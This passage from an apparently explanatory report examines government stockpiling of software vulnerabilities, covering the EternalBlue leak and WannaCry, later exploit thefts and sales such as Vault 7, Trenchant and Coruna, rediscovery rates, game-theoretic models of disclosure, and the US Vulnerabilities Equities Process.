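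Duplicate reports from honest finders are better evidence of how long a stockpile of vulnerabilities lasts than of how many attackers share it. An honest finder ends the secret by reporting it, which is at least as bad for the agency as rediscovery by a rival who keeps quiet. The report helps the people who use the software, while the silent rival endangers them. Attackers may find fewer of the same vulnerabilities than bounty hunters do, because they work on different targets, or more, because they have no reason to stop looking at a product that pays no bounty.

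## What happens when a stock of exploits leaks?

The most expensive known leak of a stock of exploits involved Windows tools that the NSA lost before 2017. Attackers used them in two worldwide outbreaks that did billions of dollars in damage, and hospitals, shipping companies and other computer users paid for nearly all of it.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It sent the target malformed messages that overran a reserved piece of memory, much as the caption does in the photo viewer, which gave it control of the core of the operating system. Nobody using the target machine had to open a file or type a password, so EternalBlue could be built into a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself.

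People at the NSA understood the danger. According to Washington Post reporting in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years, and some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw. The Post's sources called the intelligence EternalBlue produced "unreal". IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* repeats a former official's warning that the whole Defense Department would be vulnerable if a target discovered the exploit and turned it on the United States.

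In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools, starting with some for network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Fortune (2016) reported that FBI-led investigators were looking at a mistake about three years earlier, when someone working for the agency had left these tools on an outside computer. The investigators doubted that an insider like Edward Snowden had leaked the tools or that Russia had broken into NSA headquarters. The person who made the mistake soon admitted it, but the NSA did not warn the manufacturers, because it watched for other people using the tools and saw none. How the NSA's Windows tools got out has never been publicly established.

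Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, recounts that the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned that the Shadow Brokers had EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a date CERT-EU confirms, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and DoublePulsar, a backdoor for loading further malware onto a machine.

The WannaCry worm appeared on 12 May. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, and it infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine. It would have infected more if a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had not registered a web address he found in the code, which turned out to stop most copies from spreading. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also demanded a ransom, but its victims had no way to recover their files. The American and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russian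 military intelligence for NotPetya.

Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack at "billions of dollars", which is about as precise as the evidence allows. A common estimate for WannaCry, $4 billion, came from the risk-modelling firm Cyence within days of the attack. The common figure for NotPetya is more than $10 billion, from a White House assessment that a former official confirmed to Wired in 2018. The losses victims reported are smaller but more reliable. Britain's health department put WannaCry's cost to the National Health Service (NHS) at £92 million, and six of the companies that NotPetya hit hardest, including Merck and Maersk, reported about $2.3 billion between them.

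### What the patch prevented

If the NSA had not warned Microsoft, the Shadow Brokers would have released a working exploit for most of the world's Windows computers before any fix existed. Because of the warning, Microsoft released an update in March, 59 days before WannaCry, and anyone who installed it was safe from EternalBlue.

Some people could not install a patch in time, because Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and released a free patch for it only after WannaCry had struck. But Kaspersky, a Russian security company, estimated that about 98% of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which had had a patch since March. Britain's National Audit Office likewise found that most of the infected NHS machines ran a supported but unpatched Windows 7. WannaCry's damage therefore came mainly from the delay between a patch's release and its installation.

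The NSA could have helped shorten that gap. Goodin notes that the officials who warned Microsoft failed to tell anyone else how serious the flaw was. A hospital's IT department saw another critical Windows update in March and had no way of knowing that a finished exploit for the flaw it fixed was about to become public.

Patching was less effective against NotPetya. The attackers got in through hijacked updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya then spread using EternalBlue, a second leaked NSA exploit, and passwords it collected from each infected machine. With passwords from one unpatched computer, it could infect a network of patched ones. Its makers would presumably have attacked Ukraine even without the NSA's exploits, so it would be wrong to blame the leak for the full $10 billion in damage.

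The NSA could write new exploits, but it could not hide its past use of the leaked tools, because anyone with old network records could now search them for traces.

### Tools captured in use

At least one other group had some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that a Chinese espionage group of that name used a version of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, and against a Belgian educational institution an hour later. To install it, Buckeye used its own exploit tool, which relied on two Windows zero-days. Two of the leaked NSA exploits used one of these flaws, and Microsoft fixed it in the same March 2017 update that stopped EternalBlue. The NSA had therefore lost exclusive use of that flaw nearly a year before the patch.

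Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools, but thinks it may have reconstructed them from network traffic recorded during an NSA attack. It considers a poorly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider less likely. Buckeye's variant of DoublePulsar worked on newer versions of Windows than the leaked variant did. Buckeye also never used the NSA's framework for managing the tools, which would fit a group that had captured only a few of them.

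The shared flaw was useful only to an attacker who knew how the target's memory was laid out. The NSA's exploits used other flaws to learn the layout. Buckeye lacked those and used a zero-day of its own, which Microsoft did not patch until March 2019, after Symantec had reported it. In Swire's terms, L was high, because a target or bystander had apparently learned enough from the attacks to build an exploit.

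The security company Check Point described an earlier case in *The Story of Jian* (2021). Jian is an exploit that gives someone who already has limited access to a Windows machine full control of it. APT31, another Chinese group, was using it by 2015. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017 after Lockheed Martin reported an attack, and researchers believed the exploit was Chinese-made. Check Point later matched it to a 2013 NSA exploit that was among the Shadow Brokers' files, and concluded that APT31 had copied the NSA's version. The group may have captured that version on a Chinese target's network, on someone else's network that it was watching, or on the NSA's own servers.

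The NSA could replace both sets of tools, but it had no reason to unless it knew someone had copied them. Meanwhile, the loss harmed the organisations that Buckeye and APT31 broke into. From June 2017 someone also used Buckeye's exploit tool against targets in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, but Symantec does not know whether this was still Buckeye or another group.

### An insider and a sale

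In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, thousands of pages about the CIA's hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, who had written such tools for the agency, had copied the material from a backup in April 2016. A CIA task force found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. In 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

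The CIA could replace its exploits and servers, at a cost prosecutors put at hundreds of millions of dollars, but it could not withdraw the leaked explanations of how its exploits worked. Although WikiLeaks withheld most of the code at first, Cisco's engineers found a flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches by reading the documents. An outside researcher wrote a working exploit from the description before Cisco had a patch. Cisco's customers therefore bore some of the risk, though the CIA seems to have suffered more from this leak than the NSA did from the leak of EternalBlue.

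Peter Williams sold exploits belonging to his employer, Trenchant, a contractor that develops hacking tools for the American government and its allies. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports from court records that he approached the Russian broker Operation Zero under a false name in April 2022 and sold it an exploit for about $240,000. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, so he took the code out on a portable hard drive.

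In October 2024, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. It had Williams, who became general manager that month, oversee the inquiry. The inquiry found no break-in, and the company later fired another employee, who says he stole nothing. Williams signed one more sales contract, for $500,000, in June 2025, when he knew that the FBI was investigating. He confessed that August.

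A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in February 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he sold eight components and admitted that this had cost Trenchant $35 million. The basis for that figure is unclear. Zetter Zero Day reports that Williams gave it to the FBI as an estimate for at least two of the tools, and that his lawyer complained of seeing only a summary of the losses the day before the hearing. The contracts promised Williams just over $4 million.

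They also promised extra payments if the exploits kept working, and in one case $10,000 a month for support. Routine updates can break an exploit, so a buyer who cannot repair a stolen one may soon be unable to use it. By selling support, Williams was selling some of Trenchant's expertise along with its code.

Trenchant could not recall the copies, though it could develop new exploits. Operation Zero resold some of them to at least one other buyer, according to American officials, and Williams noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written. The court records do not name the products that the exploits attack, so people who use those products cannot tell whether they are at risk. The US Attorney said the tools would have let Russia into millions of devices, but that figure refers to potential access, and nobody has published a count of victims.

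### Coruna

Coruna is a kit for breaking into iPhones that several groups have used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counts 23 exploits in five chains, which target iPhone software released between 2019 and December 2023. In February 2025, a surveillance company's customer was using parts of the kit. That summer, suspected Russian spies placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year Chinese criminals were using it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency.

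Apple had fixed all the vulnerabilities before Google saw Coruna exploit them, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). The victims were people who had not updated their phones. CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* reports that iVerify, which sells phone security, counted at least 42,000 affected devices. In November 2026, almost three years after Apple fixed the newest of the browser flaws, criminals were still spreading the kit through online advertisements in more than 47 countries, according to Roshan and Stein's *MoldyRoost* (2026).

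The kit also shows that its developers replaced individual exploits they had lost, while the framework and the skill that went into it remained useful. Kaspersky's *Coruna* shows that one exploit in the kit updates one used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the company found on its own employees' iPhones and exposed in 2023. All five exploits for the core of the operating system share underlying code, and the developers wrote two of them after the exposure.

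Other people now have the framework too. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups have acquired advanced techniques that they can combine with newly found flaws. Five of the exploits get past pointer authentication, a defence in Apple's processors that detects tampering with the addresses a program will jump to. This defence obstructs return-oriented programming. Google lists the version of Apple's software that fixed each of the other 18 exploits, but puts a question mark for these five. They may well be fixed, since the framework fails on the latest iPhone software.

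Nobody has proven who built Coruna. iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026) says the United States "very likely" did. An iVerify co-founder told CyberScoop that comments in the code resembled the in-jokes of American defence programmers. Russia blames the United States for Operation Triangulation, and the NSA declined to comment on that accusation. Google and Kaspersky do not name a developer. The timing of Williams's exploit sales fits, but nobody has publicly shown that Coruna came from Trenchant or any other government supplier. It is therefore also unknown when Coruna's owner noticed the loss or whether the owner warned Apple.

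### How long the losses went unnoticed

The cases with usable dates suggest that an owner learns of a leak quickly only if the new holder wants attention.

| What leaked | Outsiders had it by | How it came to light | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vault 7 | April 2016 | WikiLeaks published it in March 2017 | 11 months |
| Trenchant's exploits | April 2022 | Trenchant heard of a broker selling one in October 2024 | 30 months |
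| Buckeye's NSA tools | March 2016 | Symantec reported them in May 2019 | 38 months |
| Jian | 2015 or earlier | Check Point traced it to the NSA in February 2021 | About 6 years |

The last two intervals are measured to the dates of the public reports, and the NSA may have known sooner. The CIA's task force drew the same lesson from Vault 7, writing that the agency might still be unaware of the loss if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet.

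### Two readings of EternalBlue

Critics of stockpiling treat EternalBlue as their best evidence. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. An article in The Conversation argues that if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, many more people would have been protected by 2017, because new versions of Windows would have shipped with the fix. The NSA would also have had far less reason to build and keep an exploit. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) adds that the agency apparently turned to the government's equities process only when it could no longer prevent the leak.

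Others blame poor custody and slow patching. EternalBlue did little public harm while the NSA had control of it, and most of WannaCry's victims had gone two months without installing a free update. Earlier disclosure would not have ruled out a worm either. Microsoft patched a similar Windows flaw in October 2008, and within weeks criminals had released Conficker, a worm that infected millions of machines. But unlike Conficker's authors, who had to assemble an attack themselves, WannaCry's got one that the NSA had refined for years.

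Exploits are also hard to protect. The NSA, the CIA and Trenchant all had strong reasons to secure their tools, and all failed. Even secure storage can't stop a rival from capturing an exploit by recording an attack that uses it. Anyone deciding whether to keep a vulnerability secret should assume that others might obtain it, and weigh that risk against the intelligence it brings.

The NSA could have avoided much of the damage without giving up stockpiling, by reporting the flaw as soon as it had reason to suspect a leak. Suppose, using invented rates, that 10% of computers never get a patch and that the unpatched share of the rest halves every 60 days. On the day of WannaCry, 59 days after Microsoft released the actual patch, about 56% of computers would still have been vulnerable. If Microsoft had released it in mid-August 2016, when the Shadow Brokers first appeared, the figure would have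 been about 14%, though Microsoft would have needed some time to write the patch. Five years' notice would have reduced the figure only to 10%, or somewhat lower as people replaced old machines. It is not publicly known whether the NSA suspected in August 2016 that its Windows tools had leaked, but the Shadow Brokers were already offering to sell more than they had published.

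## When is it better to keep a vulnerability than to have it fixed?

A government has the best case for keeping a vulnerability secret when the vulnerability gives access that nothing else would, few others are likely to find or steal it, and the government's own country hardly uses the affected software. The last condition rarely holds, because intelligence agencies mostly want to break into the same phones, browsers and operating systems that their own citizens use. So keeping a vulnerability usually means accepting some risk at home, and most of the debate is about how large that risk is.

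### What the holder gains

Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, make the fullest argument for keeping vulnerabilities in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016). They point out that tapping a foreign target's messages once meant risking someone's life for little information, whereas hacking collects more and puts nobody in danger. Without zero-days, an agency would fall back on less reliable methods or on mass surveillance that also monitors innocent people. Police forces also want zero-days to unlock iPhones, read encrypted messages or locate people using Tor, a browser that hides its user's location.

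This shows that some vulnerabilities are worth keeping, but it doesn't help much in deciding which ones. Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* objects that Aitel and Tait judge disclosure by what intelligence agencies lose from it, although the government set up its equities process to weigh other interests too. Schwartz and Knake (2016), in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*, wanted to make that process permanent and accountable.

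Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau proposed a compromise for police work in their 2014 article *Lawful Hacking*. The FBI was worried about suspects who used services it could not tap, and wanted companies to build in access for wiretaps. Bellovin and his co-authors argued that this would add a new weakness to everybody's devices, whereas the police could get into a suspect's device through existing flaws. They also thought that the police should by default report each flaw to the vendor as soon as they found or bought it, even if they meant to use it. Patches take time to write and install, so the police would often still have long enough to use the flaw.

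Aitel and Tait call a similar idea, under which agencies would use a vulnerability briefly and then report it, "mindbogglingly terrible". They say that an agency needs about two years to make full use of a newly discovered vulnerability, so a short limit would waste most of the work. That objection is stronger for a spy agency that wants to stay in a foreign network for years than for police with a warrant to search one phone. But faster patching would also make the compromise less useful to the police. If a suspect's phone updates itself within days, the police may never get to use an exploit that they report on the day they buy it.

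### Nobody but us

NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", is the claim that only the holder can find or use a given vulnerability. If the claim is true, the holder can keep the vulnerability without endangering its own citizens. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA until 2005, explained the idea to the Washington Post in 2013 with the example of an encryption weakness that takes a basement full of supercomputers to exploit. He did not think the NSA had a duty to get such a weakness patched.

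The claim depends on what keeps other people out. Computing power gets cheaper, so a weakness that needs a supercomputer today may need much less in ten years. A secret key can keep others out for longer, but that protection can also fail. Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers that the NSA promoted, contains a constant, and whoever chose the constant could have kept a key that predicts the numbers. Juniper Networks built Dual EC into its firewalls with a constant of its own. In 2012 intruders replaced that constant with a different one, which let them decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls without stealing anyone's key. Juniper announced its discovery of the change only in December 2015.

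Most software flaws are protected from other attackers only by being hard to find. BUSBY's records suggest that flaws lose this protection at a rate of between 6% and 13.5% a year, and AI models have probably weakened it. The protection is even weaker if an agency bought the exploit. Common Dreams (2016) notes that the NSA was a customer of the French broker Vupen, and that without a promise of exclusivity the NSA could not assume that nobody else had the same exploit.

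### Does disclosure disarm only one side?

Aitel and Tait argue that disclosing vulnerabilities weakens the United States and does little to its rivals. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have no comparable policy, and in 2016 there was no clear evidence that Russian or Chinese zero-days overlapped with American ones. If the United States and Russia each held 100 vulnerabilities, with five in common, and the United States reported all of its own, it would have none left and Russia would still have 95.

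Schneier responds to this sort of argument that everyone uses the same software, so a government cannot leave its enemies' computers open without also leaving its own open. The five shared vulnerabilities are also only the current overlap. Disclosing the other 95 protects Americans from anyone who would have found them later, including criminals.

Nobody could compare the two countries' lists of vulnerabilities, so the lack of evidence for overlap was never very informative. Buckeye was already using one of the NSA's Windows flaws in 2016, having either found it independently or captured it from the NSA.

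Aitel and Tait make a stronger case about the costs of reporting a flaw that an agency has already used. Once the flaw is public, targets can search their old network records for attacks that used it, as they could after the Shadow Brokers' leak, and find machines that the agency is still inside. In a 2016 debate that The CyberWire covered, Aitel added that a mediocre flaw may be next to a much better one, in a part of the program that the agency expects to need for years, and that reporting the first draws everyone's attention there. The report itself can also leak. Aitel and Tait say that Microsoft sends such reports to a team in India to fix the flaws, and that the Indian or Chinese government could penetrate the team without much trouble.

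Some of this damage occurs whether or not the agency reports the flaw, because the targets search the same records if an outsider publishes it. Keeping quiet delays the search and may give the agency time to finish its operations, but the agency then can't control when the search happens.

They also argue that a large stock would make an agency more resilient. Writing in the week that the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools, they concluded that an agency should hold many spare exploits in case it suddenly has to replace a whole set. But the spares would help only the agency, and storing them with everything else would let the next thief steal more exploits.

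The disagreement about individual cases is narrower than this suggests. Aitel and Tait would report a flaw that the agency will not use, or one in software that Americans use often and their adversaries rarely use. They accept that it makes sense for an agency to report a zero-day it fears has been compromised, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. They could see some value in reporting flaws in bundles of hundreds, because they think that reporting them one by one does almost nothing to make a program safer.

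### Are there too many flaws for one fix to matter?

How much fixing a single reported flaw helps depends on how many flaws the program has. Suppose an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each one. If there are six, he has a 74% chance of finding at least one, and fixing one of the six lowers this to 67%. If there are 60, he is almost certain to find one whether or not one is fixed.

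Schneier asked in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful, and the security researcher Dan Geer took up the question in a speech that summer. Geer suggested that the American government offer ten times any competing bid for every vulnerability on the market and publish them all. The plan makes sense only if vulnerabilities are fairly scarce, because otherwise the government would spend heavily and attackers would find more.

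When flaws are plentiful, keeping one does less harm, but the agency also loses less by giving it up, since it can find another. The argument for keeping is therefore strongest when flaws are common but working exploits are hard to build. Aitel and Tait think this is the case, because only intelligence agencies and a few companies have the skills to build an exploit that reliably gets past modern defences, and money alone cannot quickly produce more people with those skills. That was reasonable in 2016, but it is less convincing now that Mythos Preview has written working exploits overnight for people with no security training.

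Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, worked out in 2004 what plentiful flaws would mean for an honest researcher who finds one. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, and attackers break into machines whose owners have not installed it. Call the cost of these public attacks $C_{pub}$. If she says nothing and nobody else finds the flaw, there are no attacks at all. If a criminal finds it, he uses it in secret, at a cost $C_{priv}$, until somebody notices, and then the public attacks follow anyway. If $p_r$ is the probability that a criminal finds it, reporting reduces the expected cost only when

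$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

For example, if the secret attacks would do half as much damage as the public ones, the chance of rediscovery has to be above two-thirds.

Rescorla then looked for signs that bug hunters were using up the supply of flaws. He checked a government database for four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no statistically significant fall in the rate of discovery as any of them aged. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He reasoned that if the supply was not shrinking, it must be enormous, so the chance of anyone rediscovering a particular flaw must be tiny and reporting it would do more harm than good.

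The weak point is the assumption that people find flaws in random order. On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in his experience different people tended to find the same bugs, and Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. The figures that others have collected since then are well above zero. At 13.5% a year, the chance of rediscovery reaches 52% after five years, and reporting pays if secret attacks would do at least 94% as much damage as public ones. At 20% every 90 days, the chance reaches 99%, and the secret attacks need to do only about 1% as much. (Both calculations ignore the benefit of delay. Most people would rather suffer the same damage in five years than now, and a rewrite may remove the flaw before then.)

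Rescorla's result supports stockpiling less than it seems to. An agency attacks people and stores exploits on servers, which the researcher who stays silent in his model does not, so the agency's $p_r$ has to include the chance that an exploit is stolen or captured as well as the chance that the flaw is rediscovered. A leaked exploit also does damage no matter how many other flaws the program has, because its new owner doesn't need to search for one.

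His formula also depends heavily on patching. He pointed out that automatic updates reduce $C_{pub}$ and make reporting more attractive. AI models that turn a patch into an exploit within an hour have the opposite effect.

### Do programs run out of flaws?

Ozment and Schechter thought Rescorla's database was too unreliable about when each flaw had appeared, so in *Milk or Wine* (2006) they traced flaws through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

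Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fitted the data acceptably implied that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. Flaws in a program can therefore become scarce, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to find, even in a system with unusually careful developers. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), used a smaller data set and estimated a faster decline.

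The main problem with these numbers is that nobody recorded how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities, and reports also fall when bug hunters get bored and move to another program. Still, the trend seems to have continued. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox, with 1,630 vulnerabilities. They concluded that both programs had become less vulnerable with age, although newer programmers did not necessarily write safer code.

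AI models have since searched the same two programs. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Mozilla announced in April 2026 that a single Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier Anthropic model had found 22 not long before. If Firefox had been close to running out of flaws, a better model should not have found twelve times as many. The number of flaws that skilled people could find may well have been shrinking, as the earlier studies suggest, while a much larger number remained that they could not find.

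Mozilla argued that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. One test is to keep searching the same code with successive models and see whether they find fewer new defects. Another is to compare what different searchers find. OpenAI says that its tool Codex Security independently found the patterns behind four of six vulnerabilities that the developers of dnsmasq, a small program in many home routers, later fixed. If those six were a random sample of the flaws that current tools can find, Codex Security had already found about two-thirds of all such flaws, though with only six cases the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

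A program that is still growing never runs out of flaws. Suppose developers add 50 flaws a year and finders remove 10% of the total each year. The total then settles at 500. If AI raises the share that finders remove to 50%, the total settles at 100. Each fix then makes more of a difference, and somebody else is much more likely to find a flaw that an agency is keeping secret. As more AI systems search for flaws, programs could therefore move from having many flaws, where keeping one secret does little harm, to having few, where it does more. No one has yet measured how far any major program has moved in that direction.

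### When to use what one has kept

Keeping a vulnerability is worthwhile only if the holder eventually uses it, and each use may reveal it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this as a yearly decision. The holder knows how much is at stake this year, but only how likely different stakes are in later years. Persistence, $P$, is the chance that an exploit will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it now. Stealth, $S$, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder does. The discount $w$ makes a benefit next year worth less than the same benefit today. $V$ is the exploit's total value to a holder who times its use well.

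Using the exploit when the stake is $s$ yields $s + wSV$, which is this year's gain plus the value of possibly still having the exploit next year. Waiting yields $wPV$. The holder should therefore use it when

$$s > w(P - S)V$$

The value depends on how patient the holder is. If $T$ is the lowest stake at which the holder acts, $q$ is the chance that a year's stake is at least that high, and $G$ is the average stake in such years, then

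$$V = \frac{qG}{1 - wP + qw(P - S)}$$

Suppose the stake each year is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with $w = 0.9$ and $S = 0.5$. If $P = 0.95$, trying each possible $T$ shows that 3 is best, with a value of 7.23. The threshold is then $0.9 \times 0.45 \times 7.23 = 2.93$, so the holder keeps the exploit unused when the stake is 1 or 2 and uses it when the stake is 3 or more. If $P = 0.5$, the threshold is zero because the exploit is as likely to be lost unused as used, so the holder should use it at once.

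The next table is based on the assumption that rediscovery is the only way to lose an unused exploit. Its first three rates come from the earlier estimates for single vulnerabilities.

| Rediscovery per year | $P$ | Threshold | Holder acts at | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% | 0.943 | 2.87 | 3 or more | 7.19 |
| 13.5% | 0.865 | 2.24 | 3 or more | 6.81 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.78 | 2 or more | 6.60 |
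| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | Any stake | 6.36 |

The value falls only a little because the table keeps stealth at 0.5. In one example, Axelrod and Iliev assume instead that using the exploit halves its chance of surviving the year. On that assumption, a fall in $P$ from 0.95 to 0.5 cuts the value by about a third, from 7.0 to 4.5.

Faster rediscovery therefore weakens the case for keeping vulnerabilities secret, but it also gives agencies a reason to use them sooner. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market in zero-days to encourage early use, because exploits don't last as long when more people are finding flaws. AI models presumably have the same effect. An agency that expects a model to find the best vulnerabilities it holds within months can report them, or it can use them while they still work, perhaps for purposes it would once have thought too trivial.

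Waiting is more valuable when the stakes are far higher in a few years than in the rest. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder with $P = 0.95$ should wait until they reach 16. Axelrod and Iliev think the stakes in international crises are more like these. They warn that a country should not judge its own security by the attacks it sees in quiet times, since a rival may be saving its best exploits for a war.

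"Timing of Cyber Conflict" applies its model to several real cases, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet's persistence, the chance that it would stay usable if held back, was low because it relied on four zero-days and could have failed if a defender had found a critical one. It was also stealthy, escaping detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. Low persistence and high stealth both favour early use, and the attackers apparently did use it as soon as they could.

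The counterexample is China's abrupt halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then began developing other suppliers. China could probably have kept that leverage for years, and Axelrod and Iliev think it should have saved it for something more important. These cases illustrate the model better than they test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence, stealth and stakes after they knew what had happened.

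The model also omits the option to report the flaw and the harm of leaving one's own citizens exposed. A government could subtract that harm from $V$ for each year it keeps the exploit, but it would have to estimate it first. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that even the gains are hard to estimate, and that they left out rivals who hold exploits of their own.

### Two states with the same software

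*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two hostile states that depend on the same software. A state that finds a flaw must choose between stockpiling and reporting it, without knowing whether its rival has already found it. If either state reports the flaw, the vendor fixes it for both, and neither gains or loses anything. If only one state finds the flaw and stockpiles it, that state gains 1 and its rival loses 1. As long as the flaw stays open, each state also loses $\delta$ to criminals and others who exploit it.

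Suppose the states are equally skilled and $\delta = 0.2$. Their average payoffs are as follows, with the first state's payoff first.

| | Second state reports | Second state stockpiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First state reports | 0, 0 | −0.3, 0.2 |
| First state stockpiles | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 0.2 by stockpiling if its rival reports, and loses 0.1 less by stockpiling if its rival also stockpiles. So both stockpile, even though both would do better if both reported.

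When $\delta$ is above one-third, one of the two equally skilled states does better by reporting, but the other still stockpiles. If their skills differ, the less skilled state has reason to report at a lower $\delta$ than the other. For example, if one state has a 70% chance of finding a flaw first, it can keep stockpiling until $\delta$ reaches 0.54, while its rival has reason to report once $\delta$ exceeds 0.18. Both report only if $\delta = 1$, when leaving the flaw open harms each state as much as sole possession would benefit it.

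This supports Aitel and Tait's complaint that a country which discloses alone puts itself at a disadvantage. It also suggests that rivals would gain from an agreement to report vulnerabilities, if each could check that the other was complying. Checking would be difficult, since a stockpile is a few files on a computer that inspectors would be unlikely to see.

However, the game assumes that patches work instantly, which makes reporting look better than it is. It also assumes that both states depend equally on the software, whereas in reality the state with more computers has more to lose. In the game, two equally skilled states have a 50% chance of rediscovering each other's flaws, far above BUSBY's yearly rates. If rediscovery were rarer, stockpiling would be more tempting, because the holder would more often be the only state that knew of the flaw.

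The game also leaves out reports from anyone but the two states, though bug hunters and AI companies now report thousands of flaws. If they get a given flaw fixed 80% of the time before either state can benefit from it, every payoff in the table shrinks to a fifth of its size. Stockpiling is still each state's better choice, but the choice makes much less difference.

Both models also leave out people in countries outside the conflict. A shipping company or hospital abroad gains nothing from another country's intelligence, but it may use the same software and be harmed if the exploit leaks.

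## How do governments decide which vulnerabilities to disclose?

In the United States, a board of officials from ten departments and agencies decides which vulnerabilities to disclose, under rules that have been public since 2017. Britain, Canada and Australia leave most decisions to their signals intelligence agencies. China makes companies tell the government about flaws in their own products, and since September 2026 the European Union has required the same for flaws that attackers are already using.

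### Origins of the American process

The American process began partly because NSA hackers found some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to report them (Healey and Daniel, 2026, *After the Flood*). The government wrote a charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and kept it classified. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, admits in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that agencies other than the NSA largely ignored it until 2013. The NSA reviewed the flaws it found, but not in the way the charter required.

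The public learned of the process because of Heartbleed. In April 2014 Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and used it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, replied that the agencies had learned of Heartbleed when everyone else did. It added that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, which was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". Outsiders could not check either claim. The government did not release the charter for the process until 2016, after a lawsuit.

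Days after the WannaCry attack in May 2017, members of Congress introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written into law the US government's process for deciding which vulnerabilities to disclose. The bill did not pass. That November, the White House published a revised charter for the process, but any later president can change it.

### From discovery to decision

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless the government has an overriding interest in using a flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Suppose an NSA analyst finds the flaw in the photo viewer. The flaw must go to review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known, meaning the vendor is unaware of it and nobody has published it. The charter sets these time limits.

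| Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| The agency submits the flaw and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
| The secretariat notifies the other agencies | 1 business day |
| Agencies with a stake agree or object | 5 business days |
| Specialists from the agencies that disagree look for a compromise | 7 business days |
| The Equities Review Board decides | At its monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
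| If the board chooses disclosure, the agency tells the vendor | 7 business days where possible |

A disputed flaw can therefore take about two months to reach the vendor.

The board includes the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, along with the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA and Cyber Command are part of the Defense Department's delegation, and the NSA also runs the secretariat. If members cannot agree, they decide by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal through the committees of the National Security Council.

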